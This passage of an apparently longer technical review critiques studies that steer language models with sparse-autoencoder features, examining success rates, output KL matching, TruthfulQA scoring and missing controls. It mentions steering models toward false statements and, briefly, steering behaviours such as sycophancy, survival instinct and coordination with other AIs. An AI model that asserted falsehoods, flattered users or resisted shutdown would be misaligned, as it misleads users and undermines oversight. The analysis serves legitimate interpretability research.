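| Politics | Gemma 2 2B | 45.4 | 42.1 | 36.6 | 35.0 | 61.3 |
| Politics | Gemma 2 9B | 39.3 | 33.8 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 55.0 |
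| Truthfulness | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.7 | 31.2 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 34.1 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma 2 2B | 24.6 | 22.3 | 11.6 | 12.2 | 31.7 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma 2 9B | 19.8 | 21.4 | 9.2 | 10.6 | 27.2 |

SAE-SSV has the highest rate in every row. It beats the best alternative by 15 to 16 points on politics, 6 to 18 on sentiment and 3 to 7 on truthfulness. But even in its best cases it fails on about four attempts in ten, which falls short of the "reliable control" in the paper's title. The larger Gemma model was harder to steer than the smaller one on all three tasks.

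The comparison omits the unsteered models' success rates, so it doesn't show how much of each figure is due to steering. Elsewhere, He and colleagues report an unsteered success rate of 12.3% for sentiment on Llama, where the gain from steering is large.

It is also unclear why SAE-SSV did better than the other four methods. He and colleagues do not report how strongly they applied those methods or how they chose the strength. Unlike SAE-SSV, none of the four used a language-model loss, so an ordinary steering vector trained with that loss, but without an SAE, might have done as well.

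SAE-SSV tests each attribute in only one direction, from negative to positive, from left to right and from factual to false. Zhang and colleagues' claim is about a method that moves an attribute both ways, but SAE-SSV provides no evidence on making a review more negative or moving a text to the left.

He and colleagues' political examples raise a doubt about what the vector controls. One prompt states that progressive taxes can reduce inequality and fund public services. The steered model continues with a news item about a Republican politician with Tea Party ties who has filed a bill to abolish Arizona's income tax. The text is about a conservative but takes no position on taxes itself, though He and colleagues present it as a successful shift in polarity. In another example, on trade unions, the steered text does begin to take a side by referring to "unchecked strikes".

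### A truthfulness test that rewards falsehood

For truthfulness, an output counts as a success if the judge finds any false content, whether it contradicts the known fact or adds a new false claim. The 34.1% for Llama is therefore the share of outputs with false content. It is not evidence that steering can make a model more truthful, and He and colleagues did not try the vector with its sign reversed.

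They write that the judge considers relevance and quality on every task, but the prompt they print for truthfulness asks only about false content. A rambling answer with one mistake in it would count. Their sample outputs suggest that this matters:

- Asked whether the Hubble Space Telescope observes distant objects, the steered model denied it and placed the telescope underwater "to reduce space noise".
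- Asked whether the first text message was sent in 1992, it answered that it did not know, and then that the year was 1993.
- Asked whether the Tibetan plateau is the highest in the world, at a steering coefficient of 5 it gave the height of Everest as 5,645 metres. At 10 it correctly confirmed that the plateau is the highest and then called it a large lake and the largest inland sea.

The Hubble answer looks like the output of a model that has switched to asserting falsehoods. The Tibet answers look more like the result of general damage to the model, and the success rate does not distinguish between these two effects. Even with this lenient criterion, truthfulness has the lowest success rates of the three tasks.

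### What training adds to the contrast

He and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn on one task, steering sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B. They sorted the outputs into successes, outputs that kept the original negative tone, and disordered outputs, which were incoherent, repetitive, contradictory or irrelevant. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Success | Negative tone kept | Disordered |
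|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12.3 | 79.2 | 8.5 |
| Untrained contrastive vector | 13.7 | 73.9 | 12.4 |
| Trained without the language-model loss | 28.6 | 28.1 | 43.3 |
| Full SAE-SSV | 63.2 | 23.5 | 13.3 |

At face value, this result counts against contrastive identification. The method found features that distinguish positive from negative reviews, but adding them raised success by only 1.4 points. Arad and colleagues' distinction between features that detect a pattern and features that produce one would explain the small gain.

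But the untrained vector was also much shorter. He and colleagues scaled it to a length of 1, whereas the ten largest weights of the trained vector alone have a combined length of 9.3. They do not state which steering coefficient they used for each vector. If they used the same one for both, the untrained vector pushed the model at most a ninth as hard, which may mostly explain its poor result.

The version trained without the language-model loss suggests what stronger steering would have done. Its training keeps only a small penalty on weights and the distance terms, which lengthen the vector in its original direction. With plain gradient descent (He and colleagues do not name their optimiser), the result would be close to a much longer version of the untrained vector. If so, the contrastive direction does affect sentiment, since success more than doubled and the share of outputs that stayed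 negative fell from 79.2% to 28.1%. However, it also ruined 43.3% of the outputs. An intermediate length might have given a better balance, but He and colleagues did not test one.

Restoring the language-model loss raised success from 28.6% to 63.2% and brought disorder back down to 13.3%. He and colleagues do not specify whether they computed this loss on positive reviews. If they did, it would have trained the vector directly to make praise more likely, as well as keeping the text fluent, and much of the success would come from ordinary supervised learning.

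Better evidence on the untrained contrast comes from Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*. They compared four ways of ranking SAE features by their activity on opposed texts. In each case they took the top features, weighted them by their average activations and added the result to the model's activations, with no training of the vector and no scaling to length 1. These are their success rates on sentiment, in per cent:

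| Steering | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| CAA | 45.0 | 42.5 |
| Direction from a linear classifier | 47.6 | 44.8 |
| SAE features, by difference in average activation | 59.7 | 46.9 |
| SAE features, by difference in frequency | 47.4 | 47.6 |
| SAE features, by both differences | 45.1 | 50.0 |
| SAE features, by mutual information | 65.6 | 44.4 |

Every ranking helped on both models. The difference in frequency, which Zhang and colleagues used, added about 9 points on each. The choice of ranking mattered a good deal, but its effect varied between models. Mutual information, which measures how much information a feature's activity gives about the model's behaviour, was the best of the four rankings on Llama and the worst on Gemma. Fluency fell a little in every case, and most with the difference in average activation on Llama. The tests differ too much from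 He and colleagues' to compare absolute scores, but the gains show that a contrast without training can steer sentiment to some extent.

Liu and colleagues also found that a feature's score only roughly predicts its usefulness. They kept the top 50 features, added 50 chosen at random from the next hundred, and repeated this 32 times. Some of these random mixtures steered better than the top 100. One reason may be feature splitting, in which an SAE divides a concept among several similar features, some of which score poorly. Replacing some high-scoring features with close neighbours of the top features raised success on sentiment by 0.6 to 3.0 points with every ranking on both models.

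The sentiment result is moderately encouraging for Zhang and colleagues' claim. A contrast can find a group of features that shifts sentiment, but Liu and colleagues used a hundred or more features at a time in their analyses. They did not test whether any single sentiment feature would work the way the Extraversion feature did.

### Which features the vectors use

For Llama and Gemma 2 9B, He and colleagues list the ten features with the largest weights in each trained vector, with labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. These are the ones for sentiment on Llama:

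| Feature label, shortened | Weight |
|---|---|
| Negative feeling about film characters | −6.76 |
| Criticism of performance or quality | −3.24 |
| Achievements in entertainment | 2.79 |
| Punctuation and structural symbols | 2.32 |
| Professional achievement and recognition | 1.99 |
| Legal injunctions and restrictions | −1.89 |
| Skills in performance | −1.86 |
| Historical or legendary figures | −1.68 |
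| Misinformation and contradictions | −1.46 |
| Questions, disappointment or concern | −1.43 |

Several of these features are about films and performances, and the one with by far the largest weight is about dislike of film characters. None is simply about favourable feeling. This is to be expected from a search through film reviews, and it suggests that the vector steers film reviewing more than sentiment in general. He and colleagues did not test it on hotel reviews or complaints about late trains.

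Most of the weights are negative, so the vector works largely by subtracting features. *Can Sparse Autoencoders Be Used to Decompose and Interpret Steering Vectors?* identifies such negative components as one reason why interpreting a steering vector with an SAE can mislead. A label describes only what a feature means when it is active. Subtracting "criticism of performance" from a text that contains some should reduce the criticism, but the effect of subtracting it after the criticism is gone is unknown and can't be inferred from the label.

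The feature for misinformation and contradictions also appears in Llama's truthfulness vector, with a weight of +0.39. Steering a review towards praise therefore suppresses a feature that steering towards falsehood strengthens. The vectors for these attributes overlap only slightly, but He and colleagues did not measure whether steering one attribute changed another.

The truthfulness vectors are hard to interpret as being about truth. Llama's vector has features for errors and corrections, but its top ten also include features for punctuation, dental health and the botany of fruit. In Gemma 2 9B's vector, a feature for opinions and personal experiences has the largest weight, and others concern court rulings and vehicle diagnostics. Some of these features seem to come from the topics of TruthGen's randomly paired statements. The political vectors are easier to interpret. Gemma's vector moves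 a text to the right mainly by subtracting features for slavery, historical injustice and critiques of capitalism. Left-leaning texts raise these subjects more often, so part of the effect may be a change of subject.

He et al. attribute the low success on truthfulness to its features being more spread out than those for sentiment. Weaker steering may also contribute on Llama, where the truthfulness vector has a length of at most about 2, compared with more than 9 for sentiment. That explanation does not hold on Gemma 2 9B, where the ten largest weights have a combined length of 29 for truthfulness and 23 for sentiment, yet success was 27.2% for truthfulness and 48.5% for sentiment.

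### Transfer to new texts and damage to the output

To see whether the vectors work beyond the data they came from, He and colleagues applied two of them, without retraining, to other datasets. They tried the sentiment vector on Rotten Tomatoes reviews and the truthfulness vector on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out untruthful answers. Both tests used Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows percentages without and with steering, next to the results on the original film reviews.

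| Test | Success | Original attribute kept | Disordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 12.3 → 63.2 | 79.2 → 23.5 | 8.5 → 13.3 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 20.2 → 37.8 | 63.1 → 33.5 | 16.7 → 28.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 32.4 → 48.9 | 57.8 → 9.8 | 9.8 → 41.3 |

On the original reviews, steering raised success by 51 points and disorder by 5, a good trade-off. On Rotten Tomatoes, it raised success by 18 points and disorder by 12, or about two extra broken outputs for every three extra successes. Both sets are film reviews, so the smaller gain in success is more worrying than it would be if the subject had changed. It suggests that the vector had partly fitted GPT-4o-mini's style of writing reviews.

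Results were worse on TruthfulQA, where steering raised the success rate by 17 points but the share of disordered outputs by 32, leaving two in five answers unusable. He et al. interpret the result as strong generalisation. There is some support for this, since the share of false answers rose from 36% to 83% when disordered outputs are excluded. In one example, the unsteered model's answer explained that people using only a tenth of their brains is a myth, while the steered model's answer presented the myth as true.

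These figures are hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim of "minimal degradation" compared with existing methods. He and colleagues base that claim mainly on two measures of variety in the text, MTLD and entropy. MTLD tracks how long a passage runs before its vocabulary becomes repetitive, and entropy is lower when the same words recur. On the original datasets, SAE-SSV did better than CAA and ITI on both measures in every case. MTLD rose slightly on sentiment and politics but fell on truthfulness for every model. Entropy fell in all nine combinations of model and task, although the paper says both measures often rose on sentiment and politics.

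Varied vocabulary is a poor measure of quality. The answer that described Tibet as an inland sea, for example, used many different words. Disorder is more informative, but He and colleagues do not report it for CAA or the other methods. The claim of less damage than existing methods therefore holds for lexical variety on the original datasets, but nobody has shown that it holds for coherence or for new data.

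Neither measure would detect a change in content. In one prompt, a reviewer complains that a documentary's plot is a mess and its music generic. The steered continuation describes a heartfelt love story and a tribute to the unifying force of music. It could well meet the judge's conditions, since it is positive, fluent and still about a documentary with music in it. But it describes a different film, which would be a failure for someone who wanted the same review in a kinder tone.

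He and colleagues also never compare steering with a prompt. Their models are base models, which continue a text instead of following instructions, so the fair test would be to place a few favourable reviews before the prompt or add an opening such as "On second viewing, I loved it." If either produced positive reviews 63% of the time, there would be little practical reason to train a vector. They measured how far activations moved along random directions, but only for successfully steered samples. They did not count how many positive reviews steering by the same amount in a random direction would have produced.

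## Sentiment and truthfulness steered at equal disturbance to the output

A fair comparison of two steering methods has to apply them at equal strength, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor He and colleagues showed that their comparison did. Using the same coefficient for both methods would not ensure this, because even two SAEs trained on the same layer can represent the same concept on different scales.

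Giving every steering vector the same length does not solve the problem either, because two equally long vectors can change the text by very different amounts. Later layers respond strongly to some directions in the residual stream and hardly at all to others. It is better to measure the strength of steering by how much it changes the model's next-token probabilities.

### Output KL

Output KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far steering moves those probabilities. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ without steering and qᵢ with it, then

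$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The result is zero if nothing changes. Its unit is the nat, and researchers average it over many tokens.

Suppose a model can write only "good" or "bad" and gives each a probability of 50%. Method A, at a coefficient of 2, changes the probabilities to 65% and 35%. The output KL is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.65) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.35), or about 0.047 nats. Method B, also at 2, changes them only to 52% and 48%, for an output KL of 0.0008 nats. B's effect may be smaller only because its coefficient is in smaller units. If the log-odds grow in proportion to the coefficient, B reaches 65% at a coefficient of about 15, with the same output KL as A.

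If a model had only two tokens to choose from, methods that pushed in the same direction at the same output KL would have the same effect. A real model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so at an output KL of 0.047 nats, one method can change the probabilities of words of praise while another changes those of commas and words that shift the subject. Comparing methods at the same output KL therefore shows which produces more of the intended change for the same total disturbance.

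For small pushes the relation is simple. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) contains a proof that implies, for a vector **v** added with coefficient c,

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\,\mathbf{v}^\top F\,\mathbf{v}$$

where the matrix F records how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to a push in each direction. Doubling the coefficient quadruples the output KL. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, use this approximation to argue against matching vectors by length, since two vectors of equal length can have very different values of **v**ᵀF**v**.

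### Features trained to predict the next layer

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) compares several kinds of sparse features for steering sentiment and truthfulness at matched output KL. One kind comes from the paper's own method, S2S, which links features at one layer to their continuations at the next. Researchers normally train each layer's SAE separately, so its features have no such link.

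An S2S network encodes the residual stream entering a layer as a sparse code, then decodes it into a prediction of the residual stream entering the next layer. The first phase of training makes this prediction accurate, with 64 active features per token. The second phase allows only 32 and works backwards from the last layer. At each earlier layer, the next layer's encoder converts the prediction into a sparse code, and training brings that code closer to the one for the model's real activations. The last layer has no next layer, so Kaneko and colleagues train its network to reproduce the model's next-token probabilities. In GPT-2 Large, they could follow a feature for phrases such as "excellent performance" from layer 14 to layer 17.

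### From labelled texts to steering at every layer

Kaneko and colleagues build their steering vector **v** from a contrastive mean difference, much as SAE-SSV does in its first step. They subtract each feature's average activation on one set of texts from its average on the opposite set. They do not train the vector further, so their experiment is closer than SAE-SSV to Zhang and colleagues' contrastive search. But their vector includes every feature whose average differs, out of 12,288 per layer in GPT-2 Small, whereas Zhang and colleagues steered with one.

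The sentiment texts come from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The positive and negative sentences are about different films, so differences in subject average out only because there are many sentences. For truthfulness, Kaneko and colleagues used TruthfulQA, in which each question has its own true and false answers. They subtracted the average activation over a question's false answers from the activation on its best true answer, then averaged the differences over all questions. This cancels out the effect of topic, which the random pairing of statements in TruthGen did not do.

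They divided each dataset into three parts:

| Dataset | Finding features | Setting strength | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 sentences | 67,349 | 872 | 1,821 |
| TruthfulQA questions | 491 | 163 | 163 |

Keeping the parts separate matters because a researcher who tries many strengths on the test questions and reports the best one will overstate the effect. Kaneko and colleagues tried a range of strengths on the middle part and interpolated to find the coefficient that gave each method an output KL of 0.05 nats per token. They chose this value before looking at any test scores. In the two-token model, 0.05 nats is a fairly small shift, from even odds to about 65% and 35%.

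Kaneko and colleagues steer by adding α**v** to the sparse code at every layer, decoding the result and passing it on in place of the model's own activations. Unlike Templeton and colleagues, they do not add back what the SAE failed to reconstruct, so each layer introduces an error that carries into later layers.

### The reference point at coefficient zero

These errors change the output even when α is zero. On GPT-2 Large, running S2S at every layer without steering raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 6.8%. It also moved the output by 0.083 nats, more than the 0.05 that steering then adds. Transcoders, an older kind of sparse network that also predicts a later activation, raised perplexity by 11.8% and moved the output by 0.137 nats.

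Kaneko and colleagues therefore measure every steering effect relative to the same sparse network at α = 0. Suppose 50% of a model's continuations are positive, inserting the sparse network lowers this to 45%, and steering then raises it to 58%. Steering has added 13 points, but a comparison with the original model would show only 8. If inserting the network had instead raised the figure to 55%, the same comparison would include 5 points that steering did not cause.

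Comparing the steered model with the same model at zero steering, with the sparse network still in place, isolates the effect of steering. Someone who wants a more truthful model also needs a comparison with the original model, because a gain from steering may only undo damage caused by the sparse network. Kaneko and colleagues report only the changes in sentiment and truthfulness, without the scores of the original model or of the network at zero steering, so readers cannot tell whether any steered model was more truthful than the original.

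### Results on eight models

The sentiment test uses each SST-2 test sentence as a prompt. The model writes 50 tokens, and a small classifier, DistilBERT, estimates the probability that the continuation is positive. The sentiment shift is the average size of the change in that probability under positive and negative steering:

$$\mathrm{SS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta p^{+}| + |\Delta p^{-}|\right)$$

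The truthfulness gain is the improvement on MC1, a multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA.

The table includes e2e-SAE, a variant of the SAE whose training also rewards features for preserving the model's output.

| Model | Sentiment shift: SAE | e2e-SAE | S2S | Truthfulness gain: SAE | e2e-SAE | S2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.124 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 0.203 | 0.312 | 0.347 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.139 | 0.171 | 0.186 | 0.274 | 0.403 | 0.458 |
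| GPT-2 Large | 0.146 | 0.174 | 0.197 | 0.293 | 0.432 | 0.498 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.115 | 0.158 | 0.152 | 0.186 | 0.283 | 0.308 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.137 | 0.168 | 0.184 | 0.241 | 0.370 | 0.416 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.146 | 0.178 | 0.202 | 0.304 | 0.444 | 0.506 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.161 | 0.193 | 0.213 | 0.331 | 0.471 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.206 | 0.314 | 0.453 | 0.521 |

Steering with ordinary SAEs shifted the probability of positive sentiment by 12 to 16 percentage points, and S2S shifted it by about a third more. Kaneko and colleagues compared S2S with seven other kinds of sparse features. S2S ranked first in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and in 12 of those its lead over every other kind was statistically significant. The ranking stayed the same at output KLs of 0.01 and 0.10.

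Averaged over the eight models, e2e-SAE achieves about 70% of S2S's advantage over ordinary SAEs on both tasks. Training that takes the model's output into account can therefore provide most of the improvement without linking the layers.

Because the sentiment formula uses absolute values, a shift of 0.167 does not show that steering works in both directions. It could come from equal movement both ways, or from 0.30 one way and 0.03 the other. A shift in the wrong direction would also count as a success. The classifier learned sentiment from SST-2, which also supplied the steering vector, so a vector that mainly adds film critics' stock phrases would score well. Kaneko and colleagues did not have people read the continuations.

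### How MC1 works, and the missing unit

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. MC1 pairs one correct answer with four or five false ones, according to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a later post by the benchmark's creators. Kaneko and colleagues compute the log-probability of each answer separately, as a continuation of the question, without showing the model the other options. The model scores a point if the correct answer has the highest log-probability.

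MC1 ignores the margin between the correct answer and the best false one, as *Kalahi* (2024) points out in adapting the score to Filipino culture. If the correct answer has a log-probability of −12.0 and the best false one −11.9, a small increase can change the score from 0 to 1. If the correct answer starts at −20 instead, steering can raise it to −12 without changing the score.

Kaneko and colleagues do not state the unit of the truthfulness gain, either in the results or in the appendix that describes the test, so the S2S figure of 0.347 for GPT-2 Small could have three meanings.

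If the truthfulness gain is a fraction, like the sentiment shift, it would be 34.7 percentage points, or about 57 more correct answers out of 163. On Gemma 2 2B the gain would be 55 points. Gains this large would be extraordinary. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024) lists MC1 scores for larger, 7-billion-parameter models. Inference-time intervention raised one model's score from 23.6% to 34.6%, and TruthX, which also edits activations, raised another's from 24.6% to 50.7%.

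The gains are almost certainly not measured in percentage points. One question out of 163 is worth 0.6 points, so S2S would have gained only about half a question per run and the ordinary SAE a third of a question. The gap between them would be a quarter of a question, which is far too small to be statistically significant over five runs, yet Kaneko and colleagues mark it as significant.

The figure could also be a proportional gain, which would raise a model that started at 22% to about 30%. A gain of that size is believable, but "improvement in MC1 accuracy" would be an odd way to describe a proportional gain.

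The arithmetic doesn't confirm that the reported gains are fractions of answers. Five runs on 163 questions make 815 answers, so an average gain measured as a fraction would be a whole number divided by 815. The SAE's gain of 0.203 on GPT-2 Small matches no such value, since 165/815 rounds to 0.202 and 166/815 rounds to 0.204. A proportional gain would not have to be a multiple of 1/815. Because the unit remains unknown, the results support a ranking of the methods on truthfulness but no estimate of how much more truthful any model became.

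### What a higher score could mean

A model's MC1 score can rise for reasons unrelated to what it knows about the world. True answers in TruthfulQA often deny a popular belief, so they tend to be worded differently from false ones. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the question. Some of the tricks such a tree can use require comparing the options, which a model scored on one answer at a time cannot do. But other cues appear within a single answer. In *Judging by the cover*, a classifier using only six such cues, including negations, hedging and length, distinguished true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, where chance is 50%.

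The contrastive mean difference would pick up the same cues. A vector that makes a model favour cautious denials would raise the log-probability of many correct answers, even on the test questions, because they share the style of the questions used to find the vector. The benchmark's creators now recommend a version with two answers matched more closely in form. Kaneko and colleagues describe this version as an optional check and report no results on it.

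Multiple choice also replaces the main task that Lin and colleagues designed, which was to write an answer. A model can rank the true answer above five listed false ones and still write a different false answer when it responds freely. Luo and colleagues found that the two kinds of test can give different results. They used CAA to try to make two models better at correcting users' mistakes, and required that the models not become much worse when the user was right. Qwen3-14B passed on one of two forced-choice scores, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite failed on both. When three people rated free answers on the same 64 facts, DeepSeek passed, giving mistaken users the correct fact 17 percentage points more often. Qwen gained less than 2 points and failed.

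### Controls that the comparison lacks

Kaneko and colleagues report steering results only for methods that use sparse features. The "dense control" in their appendices is also a sparse network, trained with the next layer's full activation vector as its target, and they report no steering results for it. They did not test CAA or prompting, so the experiment does not show whether SAE features steer better than a plain difference vector at equal output KL.

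Kaneko and colleagues also don't report steering along random directions. Luo and colleagues did this on Qwen3-14B at an output KL of about 0.1, and found that 320 random directions had on average 26.5% of the effect of the CAA vector. That figure comes from one behaviour at one layer, so we can't simply subtract it from Kaneko and colleagues' results. But it shows that matching output KL does not remove the generic effect of disturbing a model. The sentiment shift is especially sensitive to this effect because it is measured in absolute values, so an accidental change in either direction counts.

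Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that methods with equal output KL can differ in specificity. For example, two methods could each disturb the output by 0.05 nats and raise positive sentiment by the same amount, but one could also change which film the review is about. The researchers did not measure such changes or whether the steered text stayed coherent.

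## Steering towards true answers

Researchers use "truthfulness" for at least four different outcomes:

- choosing the true answer from a list
- writing true statements in reply to an open question
- declining to answer when the model does not know
- producing a falsehood on demand, whether the demand comes from a prompt or from the steering itself

Kaneko and colleagues' MC1 score measures which answer a model chooses from a list, while He, Jin and colleagues' test of SAE-SSV measures whether the model produces falsehoods. Even on a single question, steering can improve one outcome and worsen the other.

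Suppose someone asks a model where a minor novelist was born. The true answer is Leeds. The model assigns probabilities of 40% to Leeds, 35% to York and 25% to Hull, and it gives each answer that often. Steering then makes it decline to answer nine times out of ten and changes nothing else.

| Outcome | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Choice from a list of the three cities | Leeds (correct) | Leeds (correct) |
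| Writes the true answer | 40% | 4% |
| Writes a false answer | 60% | 6% |
| Declines | 0% | 90% |

The measured effect of steering depends on the metric: false statements fall by nine tenths, true statements fall by just as much, and multiple-choice results do not change. If the prompt asked for a wrong birthplace, the steered model would mostly decline to give one too. Steering does not improve the model's knowledge, since the model still ranks Leeds only slightly above York.

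A different vector might shift the probabilities to 38% for Leeds, 39% for York and 23% for Hull. The multiple-choice answer would then change from right to wrong, even though the share of true written answers would fall by only 2 points.

### Filtering the contrastive vector

Kaneko and colleagues' truthfulness vector included every feature whose average differed between true and false answers, however slightly. An obvious refinement is to keep only the features that differ most. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, call their version of this idea SDCV. As first published, it scores each feature j by the absolute difference between its average activations on the positive and negative texts:

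$$s_j = |\bar{a}_j^{+} - \bar{a}_j^{-}|$$

The method keeps the k features with the highest scores, sets all others to zero, decodes the result and adds back what the SAE failed to reconstruct. It then computes the steering vector from these cleaned activations, using either a difference in means, as in CAA, or the weights of a linear classifier. In a later revision, Zhao and colleagues divide each feature's difference by its variance and amplify the selected features before computing the vector.

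A little algebra shows what the original filter does to a difference in means. The unfiltered vector is

$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_{j} (\bar{a}_j^{+} - \bar{a}_j^{-})\,\mathbf{d}_j + (\bar{\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}}^{+} - \bar{\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}}^{-})$$

where **ε** is the part of the activation that the SAE cannot reconstruct. SDCV keeps the second term and shortens the sum to the k selected features. It therefore deletes the terms with the smallest weights, which matter only if there are enough of them to add up. A stylistic habit that consistently separates true answers from false ones would have a large score and survive. The filter is a remedy for random noise in the texts but not for a systematic difference in wording, which is the more serious problem with TruthfulQA.

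Zhao and colleagues name truthfulness among the concepts most affected by noise, but did not test it. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on six behaviours from earlier work on CAA: sycophancy, refusal, corrigibility, survival instinct, short-sighted pursuit of reward, and coordination with other AIs. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is the closest of these to truthfulness because a sycophantic model may repeat a user's mistake, although it will also agree with a user who is right.

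Each success rate is the rise in the share of 50 prompts that produce the desired kind of output. These are the results on Llama, in percentage points, with averages calculated from the published figures:

| Vector | Unfiltered | k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, sycophancy | 16 | 22 | 26 | 20 | 22 |
| Difference in means, all six behaviours | 19.7 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
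| Linear classifier, sycophancy | 16 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 20 |
| Linear classifier, all six behaviours | 17.3 | 13.7 | 14.0 | 16.3 | 12.3 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that filtering generally helps, but they compare the best of four values of k with a single unfiltered result. On average, filtering slightly improved the difference-in-means vector and made the classifier's vector worse at every k. Each of the 50 prompts counts for 2 points, so even the best result on sycophancy is a gain of five prompts.

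### More informative or more true

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, did test truthfulness. Their method, sparse representation engineering (SRE), starts from pairs of prompts, one that emphasises the desired attribute and one that emphasises its opposite. They record the SAE features at the last token of each prompt and sort them into two groups:

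$$I_{+} = \{j : \bar{z}_j^{+} > 0,\ \bar{z}_j^{-} = 0\} \qquad I_{-} = \{j : \bar{z}_j^{-} > 0,\ \bar{z}_j^{+} = 0\}$$

Here z̄ⱼ⁺ and z̄ⱼ⁻ are the average activations of feature j on the positive and negative prompts. During generation, SRE raises every feature in I₊ by k times its positive average, sets every feature in I₋ to zero, and decodes the result.

He, Wang and colleagues describe the selected features as consistently active on one side, but their formula only requires an average activation of zero on the other side. Since SAE activations are never negative, an average of zero means that the feature was never active there. With 100 pairs, the formula would reject a feature active on all the positive prompts and one negative prompt, but accept a feature active on one positive prompt and no negative ones. Features that are rarely active have small averages and so are steered less strongly,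 but the rule still discards some of the best candidates.

The experiments applied SRE to layer 10 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using 200 prompts each from TruthfulQA, AdvBench (requests for harmful content) and BOLD (sentence openings that may draw out stereotypes). The baselines included CAA and ActAdd, which computes a difference vector from a single pair of prompts.

| Test | Unsteered | ActAdd | CAA | SRE |
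|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, refusal rate | 94.0% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 100% |
| BOLD, fairness score | 0.825 | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.965 |
| TruthfulQA, overall score | 0.867 | 0.940 | 0.947 | 0.973 |

The overall TruthfulQA score is the average of two ratings, each on a scale from −1 to 1. One pretrained model rated whether each answer was true and another rated whether it was informative. SRE raised the truth rating from 0.926 to 0.967 and the informativeness rating from 0.808 to 0.978. About four fifths of the improvement in the overall score therefore came from informativeness rather than truth.

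Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA to rate truth and informativeness separately, because a model that declined every question would have a perfect score for truth. An answer such as "I have no comment" asserts nothing false, so it counts as true but not as informative. With SRE, the answers became more informative without becoming less true. That is useful, but it looks more like the model became more likely to answer than better at telling truth from falsehood. If the raters gave only the extreme scores of −1 and 1, the changes would correspond to 17 more informative answers out of 200 and four more true ones.

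The unsteered model's truth score of 0.926 also leaves little room for improvement. This is surprisingly high for a small model, so the rating model may have overrated the answers.

All the steering methods increased grammatical errors. The rate rose from 0.78 per hundred tokens to 1.18 with CAA and 0.95 with SRE. He, Wang and colleagues set the steering strength by trying multipliers from 0 to 200 in steps of 10. If they chose the best multiplier using the same 200 prompts on which they reported results, some of the gain over the unsteered model comes from that choice. Neither method they compared with SRE steered random features as a control, so some other disturbance of equal size might also have made the model less evasive.

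### Features for known and unknown names

A model that does not know a fact can avoid stating a falsehood by declining to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features that affect whether Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B decline.

They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked each model about their attributes, such as a player's date of birth. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. This sorting depends on what each model can recall, unlike a list of true and false sentences, which would be the same for every model.

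Ferrando and colleagues then scored each SAE feature by Zhang and colleagues' difference in frequency, comparing known with unknown entities at the last token of the name. They kept the sign of the difference to show whether the feature was more often active on known or unknown entities. To find a feature that worked for names in general, they took each feature's lowest difference across the four types of entity and picked the feature whose lowest difference was highest. For example, a feature with differences of 0.6 on all four types would be chosen over one with 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens.

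The resulting features respond to small changes in a name. In Gemma 2 2B, the "known" feature activates on "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, while the "unknown" feature activates on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented film *20 Angry Men*. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" features were more active and the "known" features less active, as expected if the features track what the models have learned.

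Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of the model on 100 questions about unknown entities and counted refusals by searching for common phrases such as "I don't have access to". Strengthening the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B made it refuse almost always, for every type of entity. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. They also edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the "unknown" direction, which greatly reduced refusals. The effects were similar but weaker in the two larger models.

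Two of their examples show the cost. With the "unknown" feature strengthened, the model declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Without steering, it declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, and with the "known" feature strengthened it made up an answer. The possible results are easiest to see together:

| | "Unknown" feature strengthened | "Known" feature strengthened |
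|---|---|---|
| The model knows the player | It declines, and a true answer is lost | It should answer as before |
| The model does not know the player | It declines, and avoids an invention | It is more likely to invent an answer |

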